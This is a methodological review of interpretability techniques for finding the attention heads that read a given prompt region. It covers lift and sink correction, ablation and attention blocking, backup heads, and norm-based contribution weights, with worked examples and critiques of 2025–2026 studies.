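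A small change to the analysis can also change which head is chosen. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested a published technique for finding the heads behind social bias in a language model. The technique scores heads by their output rather than their attention, and each score depends on how strongly the head's output points in the direction of a reference vector built from the model's response. Alam took the 20 heads that scored highest on unfair responses and removed those also in the top 20 for fair ones, which left ten.

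The original description doesn't specify whether the reference vector comes from the model's final layer or from the same layer as the head. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 784 heads, the lists from the two versions shared only two heads. That is more than the roughly 0.1 expected by chance, but a reader could infer little about one list from the other.

Alam also couldn't easily reproduce the stored list for Qwen. Alam recovered three of the ten heads with the pipeline described in the paper, seven after switching to the reference vector used in the original run, and all ten only from the saved aggregate scores. The scores had a split-half reliability of 0.95, so noise from having too few items can't explain these differences, but a reliability check doesn't detect unstated choices in the analysis.

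The choice of heads affected the conclusion. Without intervention, 76% of Qwen's classifiable answers were unfair. When Alam switched off the stored heads, the rate was 78%. Switching off the other version's heads instead gave 87%.

The treatment of sinks is probably the most important choice when measuring attention to system prompts. Xu found that the first token was the main target of 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B and 78% of those in OLMo 1B, two open-weight models. If a system prompt includes the first token, its top head by plain lift will almost certainly be a sink head.

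Correcting for sinks can change which head ranks as most attentive. In the earlier two-head example, the head without a sink has the higher plain lift, but the head with a large sink has a much higher corrected lift.

The layout of the prompt also affects which heads are selected. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected one head when the evidence was at the front of the prompt and twelve when it was at the back, and the head from the front wasn't among the twelve. When the order was random, three runs produced moderately similar lists. For example, two of the runs selected nine distinct heads between them, and six of those were in both lists.

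Heads with the same number also need not do the same thing in different trained models. Xu trained the codeword model six times from different random starting points. One copy relied on four heads in the first layer, while another also used heads in the last two layers. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared heads across retrained copies of a model and found that middle-layer heads were more likely than others to have their closest match in a different layer.

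Some heads are much more stable. Xu examined a 124-million-parameter model before and after its training moved from one collection of English web text to another. The same five heads passed the threshold for induction both times. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, like the heads that Oskin measured on repeated phrases. This was a fairly easy test, because the two collections were the same kind of text and the second stage of training was short, but it shows that top heads can persist when they are clear specialists.

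### One function, many heads

Even when the top head reliably specializes in a region, it may provide only a fraction of its layer's attention to that region. In one copy of the codeword model, four heads in the first layer put 26.8%, 22.8%, 14.6% and 13.9% of their attention on the codeword. The top head provided 22% of the layer's attention to the codeword, and the four together provided 63%.

Xu then set the heads' outputs to zero and measured how often the model still gave the right codeword.

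| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Top head | 60% |
| All four | 15% |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 85% |

Removing the top head causes only about a third of the drop caused by removing all four. The drops from removing each of the four heads separately add up to 37 percentage points, while removing them all at once causes a drop of 69. The remaining heads therefore seem to partly compensate when one is missing.

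Larger models may spread a function more widely. In Pythia 410M, Xu found eleven heads that attended strongly to the induction target, compared with six in the 124-million-parameter model. The strongest head was less selective, though, at 203 times the baseline against 681. Going by the top head alone, the larger model would seem to have much weaker induction. Removing three heads cut its accuracy on an induction test from 3.7% to 0.85%, and removing all eleven cut it to zero. (Accuracy was low from the start because the test used random tokens.)

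Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire examined how heads divide up a function within one layer in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), using a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, aiming for only a few to matter for any given input. A piece can extend across all the heads in a layer.

One head in this model looks like a textbook "previous-token head", with about 60% of its attention on the token just before the query token. But most other heads in its layer also attend to that token to some extent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behavior to one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix, both of which matter on nearly every token and have substantial weights in several heads. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly.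 Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

This is strong evidence that previous-token attention in that layer is a single mechanism that spans several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also found what they describe as weak evidence that the heads mostly pick up different information from the previous token. If so, someone who studied only the top head would miss some of what the layer reads.

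Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found indirect evidence of something similar in a larger model, with 18 layers (*Progress on Attention*, 2025). They trained a substitute for one of its attention layers, made up of 100,000 features. Each feature carried one kind of information between tokens, using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The features also became harder to interpret and often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

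Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that attention functions extend across heads, and they call all their results preliminary. A feature that can combine heads has more freedom to fit the data, so some of the gap might appear in any model. They also found that describing two layers together took about half as many active features as describing them separately. Some functions may therefore extend across layers, in which case even reporting the top head of every layer would give an incomplete picture.

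In 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attention functions were spread over several heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. This conflicts little with Goodfire's result, because they were looking for a behaviour that nobody could recognise from any one head, whereas the previous-token pattern is visible in each head separately. In both cases, a figure for the top head covers only part of the function.

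The top head may also have other functions. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text. It attends from each line break to the previous one, but also from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the model splits into two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Someone studying prompts full of dates might have called it a year head. Another head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, yet none of its strongest examples in ordinary text contained a multiple-choice question. The head with the highest lift on a system prompt might likewise respond to something that system prompts share with many other texts, such as lists or capital letters.

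### Ratios with a tiny denominator

Some measures of a head's selectivity make the top head look even more exceptional than lift does. Xu reports that one head in Pythia 160M has a selectivity of 81,792 for the previous token, and that a head in Pythia 1B reaches 98 million.

The formula Xu gives can't produce numbers this large. It divides the attention on the target by 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens in the sequence and k is the number of target tokens. The test sequences have 256 tokens, so with one target the ratio can't exceed 255. Xu presumably divided by the head's measured average attention to the other tokens instead, as in the analysis of the codeword model. If the head puts a share p of its attention on the previous token, the ratio is then:

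p / [(1 − p)/255] = 255 × p/(1 − p)

The ratio grows without limit as p approaches 1, because its denominator approaches zero. The next table shows the attention that would produce each of Xu's figures, along with a head at 60% for comparison.

| Attention on the previous token | Lift | Ratio to average attention elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 154 | 383 |
| 99.7% | 255 | 81,792 |
| 99.9997% | 256 | 98 million |

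The ratio for the Pythia 1B head is about 1,200 times that for the Pythia 160M head, but the two heads' attention to the previous token differs by only 0.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the difference in ratio comes from how close to zero each head's attention to everything else is.

Rounding may also affect the largest figure. A ratio of 98 million implies an average weight of about 10⁻⁸ on the other tokens. Xu used 16-bit numbers for most measurements, and the smallest positive value in that format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the software stored the attention weights in that format, many would have been rounded to zero.

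In each of three models with up to 410 million parameters, Xu found one head with an extreme ratio and suggests that each model has a single, nearly perfect previous-token head. The ratio makes this pattern easy to find because it magnifies tiny differences between heads that are all close to 100%. The pattern does not hold in Pythia 1B, where a second head has a ratio of 1.1 million, thirteen times that of the top head in Pythia 160M.

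Sink-corrected lift divides by the attention that doesn't go to sinks, so a search for the highest corrected lift among 1,024 heads favours heads that attend to little besides their sinks. Plain lift avoids this bias because its denominator depends only on the lengths of the region and the prefix. A researcher using corrected lift should set the minimum non-sink mass before the search begins.

### A fair comparison

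A top head's lift is informative only when compared with the top lifts of similar regions. Suppose the top head has a lift of 15 on a shop's 200-token returns policy. For comparison, the researcher can choose other 200-token passages of similar text at about the same distance from the query token, or replace the policy with unrelated documents. For each of these control regions, the researcher searches all the heads again, using the same items and the same treatment of sinks, and records the highest lift.

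Each control region needs its own top head. Measuring the controls with the policy's top head would favour the policy, because the search picked that head for its attention to the policy.

One control region isn't enough, because top lifts vary widely by chance. If two regions' lifts follow the lognormal distribution from the first example, one region's top lift will be at least 1.5 times the other's roughly 40% of the time. Alam found similar variation when removing random sets of ten heads from Qwen, matched by layer to the stored ones. The rate of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100%. With 19 control regions, the policy's top lift would exceed all the others by chance only one time in 20.

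Comparing a single head with a threshold based on ordinary heads doesn't solve the problem. Xu measured attention to random positions 500 times per model and used the 99th percentile as the noise threshold for induction. In Pythia 160M, 18.1% of heads passed it, and in OLMo 1B, 4.7% did, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance. But in a model with 1,024 heads, about ten would pass by chance, so it would be unsurprising for the top head to pass.

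The researcher should also show the full distribution over heads. The table below compares the lognormal example with the earlier invented model in which ten heads specialise in the region.

| | Lognormal example | Ten specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| Average lift | 1 | 1 |
| Median lift | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Top lift | 15 | 50.5 |
| Top head's share of the region's attention | 1.5% | 5% |
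| Top ten heads' share | 9% | 50.5% |
| Heads that provide half of the region's attention | about 160 | 10 |

The averages are equal and the medians are close. The top lifts differ, but a top lift alone doesn't show how many other heads attended to the region. The last two rows show how many did. A chart of all the lifts in descending order gives more detail, and adding the curves for the control regions shows whether the policy has more high-lift heads than comparable text.

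Heads that stand out on such a chart may still have no special effect on the output. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) examined sets of 100 heads chosen by various scores as important for processing images. These sets put three to six times as much attention on the image as any of the random sets drawn from the same layers. But using them to steer the model had effects within the range of those from the random sets.

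## When does a small set of heads do the reading, and how is that shown?

An average over all heads gives equal weight to heads that hardly affect the answer and heads the answer depends on. If a few heads carry the information from a document to the answer, a researcher who wants to know why the model misreported the document has to find those heads, and the average won't show which ones they are.

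Some models depend on a small fraction of their heads. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on a pattern-completion task and removed the 125 of its 5,120 heads that contributed most to correct answers. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing.

To establish that a small set of heads does the reading, researchers have to show that the same heads matter on new items, that they matter more than comparable heads, and that their effect comes from what they attend to. High lift alone isn't enough, because a search through a thousand heads always turns up a few heads with high lift.

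### Eight heads out of 1,600

The most detailed case that a few heads do the reading comes from *Characterize Then Distill*, in which Debjyoti Saha Roy studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital patients. The prompt is about 106,000 tokens long and lists all 5,651 candidate codes with their descriptions, followed by a summary of the patient's stay. The model names codes as it reasons in writing. It writes a code such as N18.9 one character per token, so a single token determines the first letter, which stands for a broad area of medicine. The study's 100 reasoning traces contain 2,064 of these first-letter choices.

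At each choice, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Saha Roy measured how strongly the model preferred the letter it wrote:

margin = logit(chosen letter) − ln[sum of exp(logit) over the other letters]

The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the chosen letter, measured in nats. The median margin was 6.02 nats, or odds of about 400 to 1.

Ablating a head means replacing its output with zero or with its average output. Saha Roy used the average, which removes what the head contributes to this particular choice but keeps its usual contribution. Ablating the eight top-ranked heads removed 62% of the margin in the typical case, while ablating eight random heads removed almost none of it. Ablating the top forty removed 124%, meaning the model now preferred another letter.

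That shows the choice depends on these heads. To measure how much of the choice they account for, Saha Roy copied their outputs into a run on another patient's notes, at a point where the model favoured a different letter by a median of 8.7 nats. Copying the eight outputs restored 67% of the original preference, and more than half of it in 99 of the 100 cases. Copying the outputs of eight random heads restored none of it. The top three heads restored only 16%, so studying only the top head would have missed most of the effect.

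The heads were ranked and tested on the same patients, which could have made the eight heads look better than they are. Rankings from separate halves of the patients agreed closely, so this bias is probably small.

Eight heads are half a percent of the model's heads, but they aren't enough to produce the choice on their own. When Saha Roy kept only the top-ranked heads and ablated all the others at that token, the model ranked a different letter higher, even with a hundred heads left in place. The heads also carry the model's choices whether or not they are correct, and this model assigns codes poorly, scoring 0.168 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the hospital's codes.

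### Most of the eight don't read the list

The relevant region for each choice is the part of the list with codes that start with the chosen letter. The next table shows how much each of the eight heads attends to this region. L39H38 means head 38 in layer 39. Importance is the average drop in the margin after ablation, minus the drop from the same ablation where the model isn't choosing a code.

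| Head | Importance (nats) | Attention on the region | Attention on the model's own reasoning | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L39H38 | 0.91 | 0% | 84% | 1.1 |
| L39H13 | 0.47 | 0% | 73% | 1.2 |
| L26H36 | 0.43 | 47% | 3% | 9.4 |
| L38H24 | 0.39 | 1% | 79% | 1.0 |
| L28H21 | 0.36 | 45% | 1% | 9.1 |
| L26H37 | 0.29 | 17% | 34% | 8.7 |
| L27H11 | 0.24 | 0% | 78% | 2.5 |
| L27H13 | 0.21 | 2% | 52% | 0.5 |

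The lift here is the conditional lift within the list, so L27H11 can have a lift of 2.5 even though it gives the region less than half a percent of its attention.

Three of the eight heads clearly read the list. L26H36 puts 47% of its attention there, while 16 random heads averaged about 3%. But the head with the largest effect hardly attends to the list, so ranking heads by their attention to it would have missed that head. Across the top 16 heads, the rank correlation between lift and importance was 0.00. The 62% drop in the margin therefore measures an effect on the choice of letter, and only part of it can come from reading the list.

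A few heads don't account for most of the attention either. Saha Roy found two more region readers among the top 16, and the five region readers together put 1.31 heads' worth of attention on the region. If the 16 random heads are typical, the other 1,595 heads put about 48 heads' worth on it, or 97% of the total. Attention to the region is spread much more widely through the model than the effects on the choice are.

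The heads that attend to the model's own reasoning are probably passing on a choice the model has already partly made. Saha Roy cut the reasoning short at earlier points and made the model name a code immediately. For 36% of the choices, the model could first name the right letter at some point in the reasoning since the previous code, typically seven tokens before it wrote the letter. The heads that mattered at that earlier point were mostly in the middle layers, and their top eight included none of the eight in the table. They put 25% of their attention on the patient's summary, compared with 8% for random heads. Examining only the token where the model writes the letter would miss these heads.

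### Blocking what a head attends to

A head can attend to a region but matter for a different reason. Attention blocking tests this by removing the region's tokens from one head's softmax at the query token, without blocking any other head. The head's remaining weights increase so that they still sum to one. If the head's effect came from the region, the effect should disappear.

Saha Roy did this for the two strongest region readers and for L30H11. L30H11 matters when the model writes the character that distinguishes a code from a similar one it named earlier, and the head puts 33% of its attention on those earlier mentions.

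| Head | Attention on its region | Mean loss from ablating the head | Mean loss from blocking the region | Median share of the head's effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L26H36 | 47% | 0.41 nats | 0.25 nats | 33% |
| L28H21 | 45% | 0.28 nats | 0.41 nats | 70% |
| L30H11 | 33% | 0.27 nats | 0.44 nats | 100% |

Blocking the same number of tokens from other parts of the list, or from mentions of other codes, had almost no effect. This is good evidence that all three heads act through the regions they attend to. Judging a head by its attention can be misleading, though, because L26H36 attends to the region slightly more than L28H21 does but depends on it only about half as much.

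For two of the heads, blocking the region does more damage on average than ablating the whole head. One likely reason is that when a head loses a region that had 45% of its attention, every other token's weight is multiplied by 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and the head may then pass on misleading information. The control doesn't account for this because it blocks text that the head barely attends to, which frees very little weight. A stricter control would block other text that gets about as much of the head's attention as the region does.

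Blocking also doesn't show what information the head takes from the region. When Saha Roy replaced the earlier mention of a similar code with filler, the margin fell by about 1 nat on average, and replacing it with an unrelated code had about the same effect. L30H11 acts by reading that spot, but these edits don't establish that it picks up which code is there.

### Heads that matter everywhere, and heads that oppose the choice

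Saha Roy also ran the ranking procedure at random points in the model's prose, well away from any code, with a randomly drawn letter in place of the chosen one. It should have found no effects there. After a standard correction for testing many heads at once, it still labelled 309 heads as having a positive effect and 282 as having a negative one.

These effects were real but unrelated to choosing a code. Some heads sharpen or flatten the model's preferences among letters throughout the text, which moves the margin of any letter. Subtracting each head's average effect at the random points solved the problem. When Saha Roy then compared one half of the random points with the other, the procedure found no heads. A significance test shows that a head has some consistent effect, but showing that the effect is specific to the task requires a comparison with random points.

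A head's attention to the region also doesn't show whether the head supports or opposes the chosen letter. The 16 heads that most supported the letter had a lift of 3.54 on the region, the 16 that most opposed it had 3.11, and random heads had 0.87. Ablating the eight heads that most opposed the letter raised the margin by 36%. A search for high lift would therefore find both kinds of head, and blocking some of them would raise the margin.

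### Choosing heads by attention and testing them by ablation

Saha Roy ranked heads by their effect and then looked at their attention. Most studies of attention need something closer to the reverse, which is to rank heads by their attention and then measure their effect. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts give three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeat one of the letters. After a second "B", the model should favour "blue" over the other two colours.

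Erramilli ranked all 784 heads by how much more they attended to the right value than to the wrong ones, then ablated each of the top 32 on a separate set of prompts and chose eight with reliable effects, at most two from any layer. On 256 further prompts, ablating the eight together lowered the model's preference for the right value by 3.454 logits, compared with 0.170 for eight control heads.

The separate prompts rule out the winner's curse, so these eight heads clearly matter for the task. Erramilli paired each head with a control from the same layer that shared its keys and values, and took attention and output size into account in the matching. But the controls had low scores for this kind of copying, so they presumably attended to the right value much less. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether two heads with equal attention to the value have equal effects. Testing that would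 require controls that attend to it just as strongly.

The design also can't find a head like L39H38, which matters without attending to the region, because it ablated only the 32 most attentive heads. The result applies to prompts that the model already handled well. About 15% of prompts failed the entry checks, and over the unfiltered prompts, the model's actual next token was the right value only 24% of the time. For the rest, it at best ranked the right value above the two wrong ones.

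### Clear attention patterns with little effect

Pinier and colleagues found that some heads, which they call novelty heads, contributed little to performance despite their distinctive attention pattern. In their task, the model sees seven symbols in a pattern such as AAABAAA and has to supply the eighth, here B. Novelty heads attend mostly to the symbol that appears only once, and people who did the same task shifted their gaze in a similar way. In this example the odd symbol is also the answer, so the attention pattern alone would strongly suggest that these heads solve the task.

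Removing the 800 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that best fitted this profile lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. Across 17 models, removing novelty heads did less damage on average than removing random ones. Removing the heads that contributed most to the right answer lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal did. Random sets probably do more damage than novelty heads because they include some of those important heads.

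These results show that attention is a poor guide to which heads matter, but they don't prove that nothing reads the odd symbol. On average, 47% of a model's heads fitted the novelty profile, while the 800 heads removed from the Llama model were only 16% of its heads, so many others may have kept doing the same thing.

A head's attention pattern and its effect on the model can also emerge at different times during training. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) compared model checkpoints from different stages. In two models, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token already did damage about two billion training tokens before that attention pattern appeared. At one stage, removing heads that attended sharply to the previous token had no detectably greater effect than removing random heads. Xu therefore treats a selective attention pattern as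 a hypothesis that ablation has to confirm.

### What an ablation has to get right

An ablation can be wrong without its results showing it. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake in existing ablation code for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Each head's result occupies its own block of numbers until the output matrix mixes the blocks. The code zeroed a block after the mixing, which erased a little of every head's contribution instead of one head's entire contribution. The effects it measured had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

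With the code corrected, Huang tested a simple form of copying. The prompt contains four words, then the first three again, and the model should produce the fourth. Huang used half of the 200 examples to choose the five heads with the largest ablation effects, and the other half to measure those effects. In the second half, ablating one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect as the chosen five.

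Huang then tested whether the five heads were specific to copying by ablating them while the model did simple arithmetic. The effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger than the effect on arithmetic, so about two thirds of the 0.412-nat effect on copying also appeared in arithmetic. Random heads produced a difference that large 7.8% of the time. In a rerun with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and random heads matched it 27% of the time. The five heads matter, but they may support many tasks, since four of them are in the first two layers and all later layers depend on the output of those two.

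In this study, log-probability could register changes that accuracy would miss. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the sums. Accuracy on the sums therefore couldn't fall, and accuracy on copying could miss a large drop in the right answer's probability if that answer still ranked first.

The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. A head never outputs exactly zero in normal use, so zeroing it can do damage just because later layers receive something unfamiliar. When Erramilli tested both versions on the same heads, replacing outputs with zero instead of an average raised the drop from 3.454 to 4.080 for the chosen heads, but about tripled it for the controls, from 0.170 to 0.528. Small effects from zeroing are therefore less trustworthy than large ones.

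### A necessary head may not do what its name suggests

Once ablation has shown that a head matters, researchers often give it a role, such as "the head that selects addition". Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested such roles in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

One of the most promising cases was a set of five heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses to add and subtract times of day. Ablating them worsened performance by 1.875 nats on these problems and by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds. Restoring the leading head's normal output on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% on the answer's tokens. The head may therefore read from the prompt which operation to perform.

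If so, moving its output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should push the model towards adding. The log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209 nats. But moving the output between two problems with the same operation raised the log-probability of the source problem's answer by more, 1.338 nats. Quirke concludes that the head carries broad context from the prompt, and sees no sign that it carries a specific instruction to add.

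None of the heads in these transfer tests cleanly transferred a computation from one prompt to another. A signal that transfers between prompts may still exist elsewhere, because the tests covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the method had been only partly validated on cases with known answers.

Copying the clinical-coding heads' outputs from one patient to another did transfer a choice, but the choice was which letter to write. That is closer to transferring an answer than a way of finding one. Copying a head's output shows what it passes on, but blocking attention is still necessary to show where that information came from.

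### Backup heads

As in the codeword model, removing heads one at a time can understate their combined effect. If two heads both read the returns policy and either one is nearly enough for the right answer, removing only one may change the answer very little.

| Heads ablated | Margin for the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| A | 3.6 |
| B | 3.8 |
| A and B | 0.5 |

Removing both heads causes a drop of 3.5, much more than the sum of their separate drops, 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. One way to divide the 3.5 fairly is the Shapley value, which averages each head's drop over both orders of removal. Removing A causes a drop of 0.4 if it goes first and 3.3 if B is already gone, an average of 1.85. The average for B is 1.65, and the two averages sum to 3.5.

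GPT-2 small also contains heads that behave like this. If a prompt says that Alice and Bob went shopping together and ends with "Alice gave a book to", the model should continue with "Bob". Erramilli recounts that earlier researchers had found three heads that promote the right name, eight backup heads that compensate when the first three are weakened, and two heads that work against them. Erramilli ablated many combinations of these 13 heads and tried to predict the effects of new combinations. A formula that gave each head a fixed effect was off by 0.486 logits on average. The error fell to 0.395 when the formula let the effect of one group depend on how many heads were missing from the others.

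For the eight copying heads of Qwen2.5-7B, the formula that gives each head a fixed effect was off by 0.121 logits, and adding terms for pairs of heads reduced the error to 0.040. Both errors are small compared with the joint effect of about 3.5 logits. But the good fit doesn't show that ablating heads one at a time would have been enough, because Erramilli fitted the formula to combinations in which several heads were ablated.

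Eight heads can be ablated in 256 combinations, counting the one with nothing ablated, so a researcher can test them all. Quirke tested every combination for sets of five heads, which have 31 besides the intact model. Some sets depended mostly on one head, such as the set for ordinary arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, while others needed all five. Forty heads have about a trillion combinations, so a researcher can test only the full set, the set with each head left out in turn, and perhaps a sample of pairs.

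Xu looks for backup in a different way, by comparing two outcome measures. When a group of heads in Pythia 1B was missing, the right token's logit fell by 52.5 times the standard deviation among random control sets, but the model's overall prediction error rose by only 1.95 times. Xu takes this as a sign that later parts of the model partly made up for the loss. There is a simpler possibility. Prediction error depends only on the differences between logits, so if removing the heads lowered every token's logit by a similar amount, the right token's logit would fall a lot without much change in the error. A margin between the right token and its competitors would help to separate the two explanations. (Both multiples are also rough, because the standard deviation comes from just five control sets.)

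Backup also affects attention blocking. If A can't attend to the policy but B still can, the answer may hardly change, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the policy. Blocking both heads at once avoids that mistake, if the researcher has found both.

### A procedure for testing a small set of heads

Suppose a researcher suspects that a few heads read the shop's returns policy when the model answers a customer. The studies above suggest the following steps.

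1. Divide the conversations into three sets before looking at any heads, and keep conversations that share a policy document in the same set.
2. On the first set, rank the heads by their attention to the policy, with the treatment of sinks and the number of heads to keep decided in advance. Rank them separately by ablation effect as well, since some important heads may attend to something else. Then freeze both lists.
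3. On the second set, measure the frozen heads' mass and lift on the policy. Do the same for unrelated passages of similar length and position, letting each passage have its own top heads from the first set. Also measure the heads at tokens where the policy is irrelevant, such as in a reply about opening hours.
4. On the third set, ablate the frozen heads together and record the change in the margin or log-probability of the right answer. Compare this with random heads from the same layers and, where possible, with heads that attend to the policy equally strongly. Repeat the ablation on questions that don't involve the policy.
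5. Block the frozen heads from attending to the policy, first together and then one at a time. As a control, block them from other text that gets a similar amount of their attention.

Five random sets of heads are too few for step 4, because the chosen heads would beat all five by chance one time in six. Huang could use 1,000 sets with little extra compute because each control was an average of single-head effects already measured. Joint ablations need a new run for every control set, so a few dozen sets may be the practical limit in a large model.

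If the heads keep their high lift in step 3 but ablating them in step 4 has no effect, they may be redundant, or their attention may have little effect on the answer. Also ablating the next heads on the list helps to tell which. If ablating the heads lowers the margin but blocking their attention to the policy doesn't, they probably contribute something they read elsewhere, perhaps in the customer's question or the model's own earlier words. If both interventions lower the margin on policy questions clearly more than the controls do, and have little effect on other questions, the researcher has good grounds for saying that these heads read the policy.

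## Does more attention mean that more information is carried over?

Ablation and attention blocking need extra runs of the model for every set of heads. Measuring what each head adds to the query token takes much less computation, because the model already calculates this in a normal run.

For each prefix token j, let zⱼ be its value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. The head adds this sum to the query token's representation:

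o = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ

Each token contributes the vector aⱼzⱼ, so a large weight on a short vector adds little to the representation. Suppose regions A and B each have 20% of the tokens. Region A gets 0.6 of the attention, with vectors of norm 0.1, and region B gets 0.1 of the attention, with vectors of norm 2. The lifts are 3 for A and 0.5 for B, but A can add at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the representation, while B can add up to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

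These are upper limits because vectors can cancel. If half of B's attention falls on vectors that point one way and half on vectors that point the opposite way, B adds nothing.

### From norms to contribution weights

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the norm of aⱼzⱼ instead of the weight alone. They applied this method, which they called norm-based analysis, to BERT, an encoder with 144 heads. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage, and had suggested that this happens when there is no relevant information to carry over. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contributed little despite the attention they received. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its vector zⱼ tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with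 −0.06 for ordinary words.

Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones in BERT, although they didn't get noticeably less attention. So two regions with the same lift can contribute different amounts if one consists mostly of common words.

A norm doesn't show whether a vector adds to the other vectors or cancels them. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account as well. Their contribution weight is the share of the output that comes from each token, measured along the output's own direction:

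cⱼ = (aⱼzⱼ · o) / ‖o‖² = aⱼ × (‖zⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(zⱼ, o)

The three factors are the attention weight, the ratio of the vector's norm to the output's norm, and the cosine of the angle between the vector and the output, which ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Contribution weights sum to one, like attention weights, but they can be negative.

The next table shows the formula's results for regions A and B, assuming that all vectors within a region point in the same direction and that the remaining 0.3 of the attention falls on tokens with zero vectors.

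| Directions of A and B | Output norm | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| At right angles | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Opposite | 0.14 | −0.43 | 1.43 |

Here, contribution lift means a region's contribution divided by its token share, as a counterpart to lift. In the first row, it is 1.15 for A and 3.85 for B, so it ranks the regions in the opposite order from lift.

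The output o can be one head's output or the sum over all heads in a layer. Cunningham and Muça Cirone mostly use the sum, so heads with larger outputs count for more.

They tested the measure on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored tokens by attention, by norm-based measures or by the size of the contribution weight, and then set the highest-scoring value vectors in each layer to zero. If a high score marks the vectors the model needs, removing them should make the model's predictions much worse, and removing the lowest-scoring vectors should do little harm. Contribution weights did best on both tests, and attention alone did worst.

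The result depends on Cunningham and Muça Cirone's choice to protect sinks from removal. When they lifted this protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, which would count as a success for attention by the rule of the first test. They exclude this result because sink tokens carry no meaning. That is reasonable for a study of reading, but the collapse also shows that a model can depend heavily on a token that contains no information about the prompt.

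In Llama-3.1-8B, they also measured how much of the variation in contribution weights each combination of factors explains (R², where 1 is everything).

| Factors multiplied together | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention and relative norm | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention and direction | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative norm and direction | 0.725 | 0.021 |

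Attention, direction and the norm together would explain all of the variation by definition. For tokens after the first, attention alone explains less than half of it, and direction accounts for more of the rest than the norm does. For the first token, attention explains almost none of the variation.

### Are sinks passive?

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14.2% of the contribution. The paper lists identical figures for a model with 3 billion parameters, so one row may be a copying error. By these figures, the average token after the first has a plain lift of 0.29, a contribution lift of 0.86 and a sink-corrected lift of 1. The sink-corrected lift is therefore much closer to the contribution lift than the plain lift is, but it is slightly too high because it counts the sink's contribution as zero.

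On the passive view, a sink lets a head do nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that a head that puts all its attention on a sink adds exactly nothing only if the sink's vector is zero. In practice the vector is usually short, so the head adds little. The same head may still be useful on other inputs. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* describes a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to various tokens in computer code but, in Wikipedia text, attends almost only to the first token.

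Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information. They found that the first token's vector tends to point away from the others, with a cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. Small weights on many irrelevant tokens could therefore add up in their shared direction, and the sink's vector would cancel part of that sum.

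For example, suppose the other vectors have a norm of 1 and the head spreads its remaining attention evenly over many of them. Their average then has a norm of √0.2, or about 0.45. Suppose also that the sink's vector has a norm of 0.2, which is an invented figure.

| Attention on the sink | Output norm | Output norm if the sink's vector were zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
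| 75% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0 |

The output is smallest when the sink has 75% of the attention, not 100%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B and take it as evidence of active suppression. But once the sink has more than two thirds of the attention, a zero vector would reduce this head's output more. Unlike a zero vector, the opposing vector changes the output's direction, and at 75% it cancels 60% of the push from the other tokens.

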